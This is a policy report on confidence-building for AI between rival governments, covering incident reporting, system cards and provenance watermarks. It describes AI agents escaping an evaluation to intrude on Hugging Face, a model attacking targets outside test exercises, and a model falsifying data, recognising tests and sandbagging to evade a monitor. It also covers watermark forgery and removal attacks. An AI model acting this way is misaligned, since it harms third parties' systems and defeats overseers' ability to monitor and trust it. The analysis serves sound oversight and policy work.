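The EU Code defines a near miss as a case where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers must report near misses only if they seem connected to a serious incident, and can leave them out of the initial report. Under these rules, the EU's AI Office would have learned about OpenAI's warnings only after the attack. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better, because an overly broad reporting duty would overwhelm regulators and discourage early sharing. The aviation system,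 which relies on voluntary reports, supports this view.

NASA's system would be difficult to copy for AI because there are so few frontier developers. A report about a particular approach could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but anyone in the industry could guess which company had lost control of hundreds of cyber agents. NASA's system also takes reports from individuals. The OpenAI employee who decided on 27 June that the evaluation could continue might describe that decision candidly to a neutral body, but probably not to a regulator that could fine his employer. SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025), but most people reporting a near miss are not accusing anyone of breaking the law.

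Public databases can't fill this gap. The two that Shoker and colleagues mention, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, consisted mainly of journalists' investigations in April 2023. They included a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that reportedly caused a dip in share prices, but journalists rarely hear about a near miss inside a company. Participants at the 2023 workshop suggested a similar database for international security incidents caused by foundation models, possibly focused on unusual weaknesses and unexpected behaviour. Rivals could consult it without talking to each other, but companies would need to contribute to it.

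### Emergency response teams

Schneier compares the Hugging Face attack to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. In November 1988, a student at Cornell University released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. Administrators had no central organization to contact for help, and within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency funded the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University.

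Most countries now have a national team of this kind. Its technicians collect warnings, help victims, and share details such as the addresses of attacking servers with their foreign counterparts. They can do this without deciding who is to blame. In 2015, a UN group of experts that included Americans, Russians and Chinese agreed that states should not attack one another's teams or use their own teams to carry out attacks.

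Workshop participants proposed a similar body for AI incidents. Existing teams could probably handle the first hours of an intrusion by an AI agent, since it would leave much the same traces as any other intrusion. They would need help with questions that don't arise with human hackers, such as whether copies of the agent are still running and whether the developer can shut them all down. Adding AI specialists to these teams would be quicker than building a new organisation, and the US and Chinese governments could use existing contacts.

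A warning can also do harm if it helps a rival's intelligence service exploit a flaw before the software's maker has fixed it. This could happen with incidents like OpenAI's, in which agents exploited previously unknown flaws. Since 2021, China has required technology companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and American researchers worry that Chinese intelligence agencies see the reports. The US government also keeps some flaws secret for its own use. A notice to a rival should therefore identify the affected systems and the signs of intrusion, but leave out the technical details of the flaw until a fix is available.

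If a stray AI agent exploits a flaw in another company's software, that company needs the details at once. Since 11 September 2026, EU law has given makers of digital products 24 hours to warn the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency of a flaw that attackers are exploiting, according to a table from the law firm Taylor Wessing. The software's maker could have less time to report than the agent's developer.

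### An agreement for autonomous military vehicles

Armed forces could share incident reports directly under the agreement on autonomous incidents that Horowitz and Scharre proposed. The agreement would focus on military systems in the air and at sea.

If a government's uncrewed boat rammed a foreign ship, the government could follow the procedure of the 1972 naval agreement, including the annual review. Its report would also need to cover whether a person was steering, what the boat had been instructed to do, and whether it did so.

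A government could blame the software for every incident. Regular reviews make this harder because they can reveal suspicious patterns, such as a navy's boats malfunctioning only near its rival's aircraft carriers. The two sides could also agree that each is liable for damage caused by its own vehicles, whatever the reason. A government that blamed the software would then still have to pay for the damage, though the explanation might help prevent retaliation.

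Even an honest government may not know at first whether a person or a machine caused an incident. Shoker and colleagues cite the USS John S. McCain, an American destroyer that collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The crew's confusion over new touchscreen steering controls contributed to the accident, and a government could need time to establish a cause like that. A standard reporting form should therefore allow the answer "not yet known" and require an update by a fixed date.

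This arrangement would suit armed forces, which own their vehicles and keep records of their orders. It would not cover a private company's agents.

### What should count as an incident?

The 2023 workshop left this question open. Shoker and colleagues suggest a possible distinction between dangerous new capabilities, such as the ability to design a biochemical agent, and large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. The attack on Hugging Face fits neither category well, because nobody misused the agents and the harm was real rather than potential.

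The state laws define incidents mainly by harm, which makes sense for protecting the public but leaves out events that would worry a rival government. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese missile-warning network and changed nothing, it would cause no deaths or damage. California might not require a report, even if Beijing thought a first strike was coming.

Unauthorised access would be a better trigger for confidence-building. A developer would report whenever its agent entered someone else's system without permission, even if it did no harm. Paul Triolo expects a similar trigger for notices between Washington and Beijing. The developer would tell the victim and the national response team, and the government would pass the notice abroad if the victim was foreign. Developers would report escapes that stayed within their own systems through the voluntary channel for near misses.

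On 13 May, one of OpenAI's agents used a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials to look for a file. On 26 May, other OpenAI agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July attack. Under this rule, though, OpenAI would have had to tell Hugging Face about each event once it noticed. Hugging Face might then have considered OpenAI as a possible source sooner when another autonomous agent appeared in July.

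The Frontier Model Forum warns that vague definitions produce inconsistent reports and that broad ones produce too many. A rule for reporting unauthorized access is fairly clear, but it could still produce many trivial reports because agents try passwords and probe websites so quickly. Developers could limit the number by reporting only successful access and by combining related events, which the EU Code already allows for similar incidents.

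### Why would anyone report?

The threat of a fine is a weak incentive to report incidents. California can fine large developers, which it defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, so a company might prefer the fine to the publicity.

The risk of exposure is a more persuasive reason to disclose. Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping its role secret. A company that admits its role before the victim discovers it has a better chance of persuading people that the intrusion was an accident. This incentive is weaker for near misses, which may leave no victim to investigate.

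Those who report incidents also need some protection. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's position is that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it is doubtful whether this will hold in practice. Legal liability could still make a company's lawyers cautious about reporting. The workshop proceedings mention remedies from other industries, including anonymised data, trusted third parties and non-disclosure agreements. These can protect trade secrets and users' privacy, but they make a report less useful for attribution, which requires a government to name the company and produce evidence.

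Reporting in stages can ease that conflict. The first notice could contain only what the victim needs to protect itself and recognise the intrusion. The developer would preserve its logs at once, because they are easily lost or overwritten, and release them to a trusted examiner if the victim's government disputed the explanation. The full account of causes could wait for the final report. The Frontier Model Forum worries that short deadlines lead to unreliable reports, but that is much less of a concern if nobody expects the first notice to explain why the incident happened.

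Governments may also hesitate to admit accidents to a rival, so they will probably find it easiest to start with cases that are already public. Experts told VOA that an initial exchange about recent incidents could show that Washington and Beijing were serious about their channel. American officials could walk their Chinese counterparts through the Hugging Face attack day by day, and both sides could work out whom they would have called on 16 July.

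## Can a rival government learn anything reliable from a system card?

A rival government can learn a few reliable things from a system card, mostly from results that embarrass the developer. It will learn much less about how the developer built the model, and nothing about how the developer's own government uses it.

### Where system cards came from

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish a page or two about it. The page, called a model card, would give the model's intended uses, the test data and the error rates for different groups of people. One example card described a program that detects smiles in photographs, with separate results for men and women and for young and old people.

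OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was about 60 pages long and dealt mostly with the risks. The "system" includes the filters and monitoring around the model. Outside experts had tried to get early versions to help with weapons and hacking, and the card showed some of those versions' answers beside the finished model's. In the technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the amount of computing used to train it, citing competition and safety.

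Shoker and colleagues see system cards as useful for confidence-building because a card can tell outsiders what a model does without revealing the research details needed to copy it. But they complain that many cards were posted on code-sharing websites that policymakers rarely visit, in language that few people outside machine learning could follow.

### Inside the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) is far more detailed. It covers refusals, medical advice, deception, monitoring and dangerous capabilities, with results from several outside testers. Its three short paragraphs on data and training give neither the model's size nor the computing power OpenAI used.

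OpenAI grades its models for dangerous capabilities in three areas. It rated Astra "High" for biology and chemistry, below High for AI self-improvement, and "Critical", the top level, for cybersecurity. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
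- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

In one test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Astra also went from limited to full privileges on a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and withheld the names of the products.

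Irregular, a security company, tested Astra separately and found less hacking ability. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and broke into browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" category. A careful reader would accept that Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessor but doubt how far it could get against the best-defended networks.

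### Would "Critical" reassure or alarm?

An analyst in a Chinese defence ministry would probably think first about the ministry's computers. Its staff may well use the browsers and phones that Astra broke into. For a time, OpenAI and Irregular knew of flaws in them that the ministry didn't know about.

OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. It accepted that this would also block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The limits mean that fewer criminals can use a powerful tool against an American hospital, but Beijing still has to consider that an American company decides who gets access and that the Pentagon might have it.

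The evidence about control is more reassuring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and held back a larger training run until 28 August. A ministry that believes this account should worry a little less about agents escaping the company's control.

The card could also help the ministry interpret an intrusion. A sophisticated break-in used to be evidence of a state, because few others had the skill. Once the ministry knows that a commercial model can find new flaws by itself, it has less reason to assume that a government ordered the attack. (State hackers gain an alibi too.)

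A "Critical" rating would alarm a rival government about American capability, though it would also slightly ease fears that the Americans are careless. Some alarm is compatible with confidence-building if the rival's estimate of American capability becomes more accurate, and a ministry that has read about the seven unsolved challenges is less likely to overestimate it.

### Cards and Cold War data

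Under New START, the United States and Russia gave each other data on their strategic forces twice a year. Every missile had an identification number, which inspectors could check on site.

| | New START data | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | All deployed strategic missiles, bombers and warheads | One model or a family of models |
| Measure | Counts, under rules both sides had agreed | Mostly scores on tests the developer chose |
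| Timing | Every six months | Usually when the developer releases a model |
| Check | Up to 18 inspections a year | Outside testers whom the developer invites |

The agreed rules mattered as much as the inspections. By the time the Soviet Union signed the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, it had reassigned three army divisions to its navy, and it argued that their tanks didn't count. The other parties could point to the treaty's definitions, and Moscow largely gave way the next year. Governments have no agreed definitions to point to in a dispute about Astra. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a Boston think tank, points out that "Critical" is a threshold on OpenAI's own scale, which OpenAI applied to its own model.

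Cards also change after publication. On 9 September, OpenAI added warnings to the Astra card that an absence of failures in its alignment tests could prove little. On 22 September it corrected health scores that had come from a misconfigured test. Anthropic changed a commitment in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 about "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", to match the wording of an earlier card. These dated corrections are good practice, but a ministry that relies on cards should keep its own copies.

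### What developers leave out

Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and elsewhere score developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 37 in October 2023, according to CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). It rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), though CRFM's website for that edition gives 41. The latest edition covers 13 companies and ranks IBM first.

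The fall is partly due to the researchers updating the indicators in 2025 and making several harder to satisfy. The earlier rise was also partly due to a change in method, as in 2024 they began asking developers to submit a report on each indicator. Even so, Meta's drop from 60 to 31 is large. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

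For a rival government, the pattern of disclosure is more useful than the average score. Companies disclosed least about training data and computing power, which an intelligence service would want to know about. IBM's first place doesn't help much either, since its models are not the ones that concern defence ministries. A high score also doesn't show that a company's disclosures are true, because the Index measures only whether the company made them.

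Long cards have gaps too. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts Google's brief overview of its Gemini 3 Pro tests with Anthropic's 150 pages, but complains that both companies described tests and withheld the results. Sometimes the evidence is in another document. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, Anthropic produced no new risk report for Claude Opus 4.8 because it judged that the model did not go beyond the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

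### Chinese disclosures

The Index scored DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time in 2025. Chinese developers have sometimes disclosed what American ones withhold. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters (weights) for each token, or fragment of text, and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so an American analyst could estimate the total:

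6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold in California's SB 53. DeepSeek also reported about 2.8 million hours of chip time, or 10¹⁰ seconds, which implies 330 trillion operations per second for each chip. The chips it named can run at that rate, so the declaration is at least consistent, though it doesn't rule out other, undisclosed training. The Astra card's training section doesn't give the figures for a similar check.

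DeepSeek's V3 report contained little about safety, but the company added a safety assessment to its paper on the R1 model during peer review, before *Nature* published it in September 2025. Both models are open-weight, so a foreign government can download and test them without relying on DeepSeek's account.

### When a model recognises a test

A good test result is weaker evidence if the model knew it was being tested. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 (36%). But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning in 50.6% of Apollo's samples showed awareness of being tested. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

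The possible error is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test. If it misbehaves in a share r of all test runs and suspects a test in a share a of them, its rate when it suspects nothing is

r / (1 − a).

With r at 0.17% and a at 50.6%, the rate is still only 0.34%. But a model might recognise a test without writing so. If Astra had recognised 99% of the tests, the rate would be 17%. (Apollo's two figures may not describe the same runs, so this is only an illustration.)

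A model that recognizes it is being tested can also look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise. Its methods included inventing identities to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. It often considered that the setting might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, these results overstate the danger. AISI is still investigating. A foreign ministry therefore can't tell whether to adjust the published figures up or down.

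OpenAI has some evidence that Astra's improvement is real. It replayed 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol after OpenAI excluded cases where either model's reasoning mentioned a test. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it suspected a test, although the exclusion would miss cases where its reasoning didn't mention that suspicion.

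Capability scores could be too low if a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid being caught. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught this in fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the result isn't evidence that it hides its abilities unprompted. But OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did, so a rival should treat capability scores as minimums.

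### What would make a card hard to fake?

Legal penalties for false statements make a system card slightly more credible. Under SB 53, developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and may do so in a system card. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

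It also lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets or US national security, so Beijing should assume that some of what it most wants to know is missing.

Developers that follow the EU Code send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on a model's risks, and must supply the model's size and training computation if the office asks. They have to publish only a summary of the report, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for giving the regulator misleading information. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation, but this larger penalty applies to documents that a rival government can't read.

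Independent replication would be more convincing than either law. A foreign laboratory can't repeat OpenAI's cyber tests on its own because the public version of Astra is trained to refuse such requests, though joint testing could avoid this problem. Software fixes offer a partial check, since anyone can confirm that the flaws existed if the browser's makers credit OpenAI when they repair them. OpenAI could also publish a hash of each flaw report immediately and the full report after the repair, which would show that it had not made up the discovery later.

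Admissions against a developer's own interest are credible without outside verification, and the Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with several. But the label "Critical" is an ambiguous case. OpenAI invites scrutiny and delay by using it, but also tells investors and the US government that it has an exceptionally powerful product, so a company that wanted to exaggerate might choose the same label.

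A rival should give more weight to passages where a company admits a weakness than to the favourable comparisons around them, though a company can admit one weakness and hide another. OpenAI, for example, states that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because Astra's written reasoning less often reveals misconduct. This admission doesn't help sell the model, yet OpenAI repeated it in its *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary that most readers would see. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* points out that Anthropic disclosed using Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated the model. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this on their own.

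### Publishing the rules instead of the results

Governments that won't publish test results may still publish how they make decisions. The US Defense Department, for example, issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them.

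A rival government can learn from US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 who has to approve an autonomous weapon, but nothing about the weapon's range or sensors. The directive requires "appropriate" levels of human judgment over the use of force without defining the word, and it allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

A foreign ministry can use OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* to work out who decided to release Astra. The *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for models rated High, and during development as well for models rated Critical. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those leaders.

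Published rules are weak evidence of how a developer will behave until something tests them. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra might be Critical, two weeks before it confirmed the rating. The delays it reported that summer fit its framework, which is some evidence that the framework affects what it does, although outsiders can't verify most of the delays. For armed forces, publishing procedures is probably the more realistic first step, because it reveals so little.

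### Models without cards

System cards mostly cover the tested versions of models that a company sells. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model with two levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, refuses some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A defence ministry has more reason to worry about Mythos, and even more reason to worry about any version that an army or intelligence agency has adapted for its own use. The ministry should not expect a public card for an adapted version.

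Models that stay inside a company can also cause international incidents. For example, an unreleased prototype did most of the damage at Hugging Face, which could not have looked the model up. SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but developers don't have to publish these summaries.

Shoker and colleagues mention a military case where a system card might have helped. In 2021, a report to the UN Security Council described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon, and specialists disputed the description. A public document on what the drone could do without an operator would have given both sides something to check their claims against, though it would not have shown who was in control that day.

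## Can provenance marks keep fabricated content from escalating a crisis?

Provenance marks can help a government prove that its own messages are genuine. They are much less useful for exposing a hostile fake, because a forger can remove the marks or use a tool that never adds them. Proving that a message is genuine is probably the more important task for a government trying to avoid a war.

A message's author can prove it is genuine by attaching a digital signature that nobody else can produce. The company that runs an AI model can make its output detectable by hiding a watermark in the text or image, which a detector looks for later. Neither method helps much with unmarked content, because a video may be genuine without a signature or fake without a watermark.

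### Signing a genuine recording

The main standard for signing media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft, Sony and the BBC. The standard's signed record is called a manifest, or Content Credential. The technical specification, *Content Credentials*, uses a photograph as its example, but the steps are much the same for a foreign ministry that films its minister announcing the end of a military exercise.

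1. The camera computes a hash of the recording. Any change to the file would change the hash.
2. It writes a set of statements, such as the camera's model, the fact that the recording is new, and the hash.
3. It lists these statements in a claim and signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
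4. It attaches a certificate, which states whose key it is. The certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's list of trusted ones. A time stamp from another trusted service can show that the recording existed by a certain moment.
5. If the ministry's staff shorten the video, their software adds a second manifest, which refers to the first and records the cut. Later users may delete some details from the earlier manifest, but the rules of C2PA forbid them to delete the edit history or the hash.

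A government that receives the file recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and confirms that nobody has revoked the certificate. If these checks pass, the file has not changed since the ministry signed it.

A valid manifest does not make the minister's statement true. C2PA (2025) acknowledges in *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* that it shows only that the record is intact and comes from a trusted signer. The signer's equipment can also sign fabricated content. In September 2025, a user got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture by misusing its multiple-exposure function. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

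### When a platform strips the manifest

Social media platforms routinely resize and compress what people upload. This changes the data, so the hash no longer matches, even though viewers may not notice any difference. Many platforms also remove the manifest. The copy that most people see then looks like any other unsigned video.

As a remedy, C2PA proposes keeping a copy of the manifest in an online store. An invisible watermark in the video can carry the manifest's reference number. Without a watermark, software can search the store using visual features that survive compression. This search finds similar files as well as identical ones, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result.

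Two governments in a crisis can avoid most of this trouble. The ministry can send the original file through its embassy or publish it on its website, and the other government can ignore the copies on social media. If Beijing didn't want to rely on a list of authorities run by an industry group with many American members, the two foreign ministries could exchange public keys directly. They would need to do this before a crisis, because a key that arrives during one could be forged.

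Signing would not require new technology, because C2PA uses the same kind of certificates that web browsers use to check a website's identity. The US National Security Agency and its foreign partners published guidance on Content Credentials in January 2025, so security officials already know about the method.

### How a text watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes the best-known text watermark. Before the model generates each token, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The output reads like ordinary prose, but someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

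Let T be the number of tokens in the text, γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and s the number of green tokens found. The test is

z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The top line is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom line is the typical size of a chance variation. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, an unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. If the detector finds 140, then

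z = (140 − 100) / √50 ≈ 5.7.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating a text as marked when z is above 4, which an unmarked text would reach by chance only about once in 30,000 cases. If someone paraphrases the text and the new version has 112 green tokens, z falls to 1.7. About one unmarked text in 22 would also reach that score, so the detector can no longer determine whether the text is marked.

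Watermarks are harder to remove from longer texts. In the paraphrased text, 56% of the tokens are green. If that share stays the same as the text gets longer, z equals 0.12√T and reaches 4 at about 1,100 tokens, or roughly 800 words. A fake treaty might be that long, but a fake ultimatum on social media would be shorter.

The watermark test is still far better than the many online detectors that guess from a text's style. When the news agency AFP gave one of these detectors a human-written report on the US-Iran war, the tool rated it 88% AI-generated and then offered to remove the traces of AI for a fee, according to Dawn's *Dubious AI detectors drive ‘pay-to-humanise’ scam*.

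A watermark can also mislead if someone forges it. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) worked out enough of a watermark's hidden pattern from a model's answers to imitate or remove it. This cost them under $50 and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. Shoker and colleagues warned in 2023 that people could add watermarks to authentic content. An adversary could copy a genuine warning, reword it to carry an AI company's watermark, and circulate the marked version as proof that the warning was fake.

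A rival government also needs access to a detector. If the developer shares its secret key, the recipient could use it to forge marks. If the developer keeps the key and runs the detector itself, a Chinese ministry, for example, would have to trust an American company to report whether the company's own model produced a fake.

### Marks in images and video

Google's SynthID is the best-known watermark for images. One neural network makes tiny changes to the pixels as the image is created, and another detects the resulting pattern. The pattern is meant to survive cropping and compression, which would destroy a C2PA manifest. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *AI War Fakes Create Chaos On Social Media During Israel-Iran Conflict* that the BBC used SynthID to expose several fakes during the Iran war. So watermarks do help catch some people who circulate fakes in wartime, presumably because many of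 them use a popular tool and don't try to remove its watermark.

A determined forger can get around watermarks. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes an attack that disrupts the visual frequencies that carry an image's watermark. Even the most resistant watermark was then detectable in only 43% of images. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller et al., 2025) shows that an attacker can copy some types of watermark onto a real photograph using just one marked image. Both are laboratory results and don't show how often people remove or forge watermarks in practice. A state's intelligence service could also avoid watermarks altogether by running an open-weight model that doesn't add them.

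Provenance marks often fail in ordinary use, even when no one tampers with them. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an audit from March 2026, covers more than 200 AI-generated images and videos that its author posted on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67% of it, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%).

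Suppose that half of the clips in a feed are AI-generated and that platforms never label a genuine one by mistake. A clip without a label would still have a 25% chance of being AI-generated at LinkedIn's labeling rate and a 46% chance at Instagram's, so a viewer on Instagram would learn almost nothing from a missing label.

Provenance marks can work when both the AI developer and the platform do their part. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the audited content from OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. But when Indicator looked in August 2026 at 13 companies that make AI generators, seven seemed to have no public detector, according to its article *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all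 the images from its own tool.

General-purpose detectors, which look for signs of AI without relying on a watermark, can help confirm that footage is real. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes* found that they were better at recognising real images than fake ones, but struggled with real pictures edited with AI. The White House had posted an altered photograph of a woman arrested in Minneapolis, and most of the detectors classified it as real.

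### Has a fake changed a government's decision?

There is no public evidence that an AI-generated fake has changed a government's decision to use force, but several have circulated widely during wars and done other kinds of damage.

The fake Zelenskyy surrender video of March 2022 was crude. The Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release something like it, and Zelenskyy quickly posted a video to deny it. Ukrainian soldiers did not surrender. The case is encouraging, but Zelenskyy was free to speak and already appearing on video every day. A leader in hiding or out of contact could not have answered so fast.

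During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a doctored video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets, and several Indian news outlets repeated the claim. Old footage and video game clips also circulated as scenes of the fighting. Such fakes can raise public pressure on a government to strike again, but nobody has shown that they did so here. The two armies' operations chiefs spoke directly by telephone on 10 May and agreed to stop the fighting, so they didn't need social media to learn each other's position.

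The Iran war, which began with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026, produced far more convincing material. *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* (Dale, 2026) reports that AI-generated videos and images had tens of millions of views in less than two weeks. They included fake scenes of Iranian missiles hitting Tel Aviv and American special forces held at gunpoint. Accounts linked to the Iranian government shared an AI-generated video of a burning tower in Bahrain, according to *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* (WTOP News, 2026).

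Donald Trump said some of the material was believable enough that he asked military leaders whether the scenes were real, according to the Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset's *Historiallisen suuri huijaus Iranin sodassa leviää kuin kulovalkea*. A head of government should react this way. An American president can easily find out whether one of his ships is on fire, but he would find it harder to check a video of an Iranian general giving an order. A small country without satellites would find most things harder to check. Dale mentions that a publication linked to the Iranian government posted a fake satellite image of damage to an American base in Bahrain. Companies that sell satellite images could sign them, which would help governments that depend on those images.

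Leaders sometimes repeat or respond to fabricated text. Benjamin Netanyahu cited a false quotation about Iran's nuclear programme that had spread from India to Israel to the United States, according to Stephen N R's *From India to Israel to US*. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fabricated article about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was false, and the matter ended there. Anyone can write false text without AI, so an AI watermark would not have helped in either case.

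A fabricated message probably came closest to causing a major decision in 2017, when hackers put false quotations from Qatar's emir on the website of the country's state news agency. The incident did not involve AI. Qatar immediately announced the hack, but 12 days later Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic relations. They had quarrelled with Qatar for years and may simply have wanted a pretext, in which case proof that the quotations were false would not have stopped them.

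### Real events that people take for fakes

The damage from fabricated content is easier to document when people disbelieve something real. On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed around 170 people, according to the Iranian authorities. Iran's foreign minister later posted a photograph of rows of small graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how some opposition accounts abroad called the photograph AI-generated before journalists confirmed that it was authentic.

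People may also doubt genuine warnings. In June 2025, during an earlier round of Israeli strikes, Israel sent evacuation notices to people in Tehran. Many recipients doubted them, and AI-generated alerts and spoofed official messages were circulating at the same time. In 2026, when Netanyahu gave an address denying rumours that he had died, some people dismissed it as AI-generated, according to Kanchwala.

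A signature could have shown that the evacuation notices came from the Israeli military, if residents had been able to check it during an internet blackout. It would not have persuaded anyone who thought the military was lying. Similarly, the Iranian government's signature on the photograph of the graves would have done little to convince its opponents. A signature made inside the camera, with a certificate from the manufacturer, would have been more persuasive because the government would not have been vouching for itself.

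Signed time stamps would also help with recycled footage. In October 2026, a video of supposed American strikes on Iran included old clips from Lebanon and Gaza as well as fake content, according to Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026). AI detectors would correctly classify the old clips as real, but a time stamp from 2024 would show that they could not depict an attack in 2026.

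### Chinese and European labelling rules

China and the European Union both require companies to mark AI-generated content. The Chinese rules took effect on 1 September 2025. In the EU, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires hidden marks. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 to give systems already on the market another four months to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026).

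| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Hidden mark | Required in the file's metadata; watermarks encouraged | Required in a machine-readable format |
| Visible label | Required where content could mislead the public | Required for deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest |
| Duty of platforms | Look for hidden marks and label content as confirmed, possible or suspected AI | None under Article 50 |
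| Notable exception | Users can ask for a copy without a visible label, and the provider keeps a record for at least six months | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |

The Chinese approach deals better with the weakness that Indicator found, because it makes platforms responsible for looking for the marks. It also forbids maliciously removing or forging them. The EU relies more on the companies that make the generators. In June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the section that includes a promise to build a detector.

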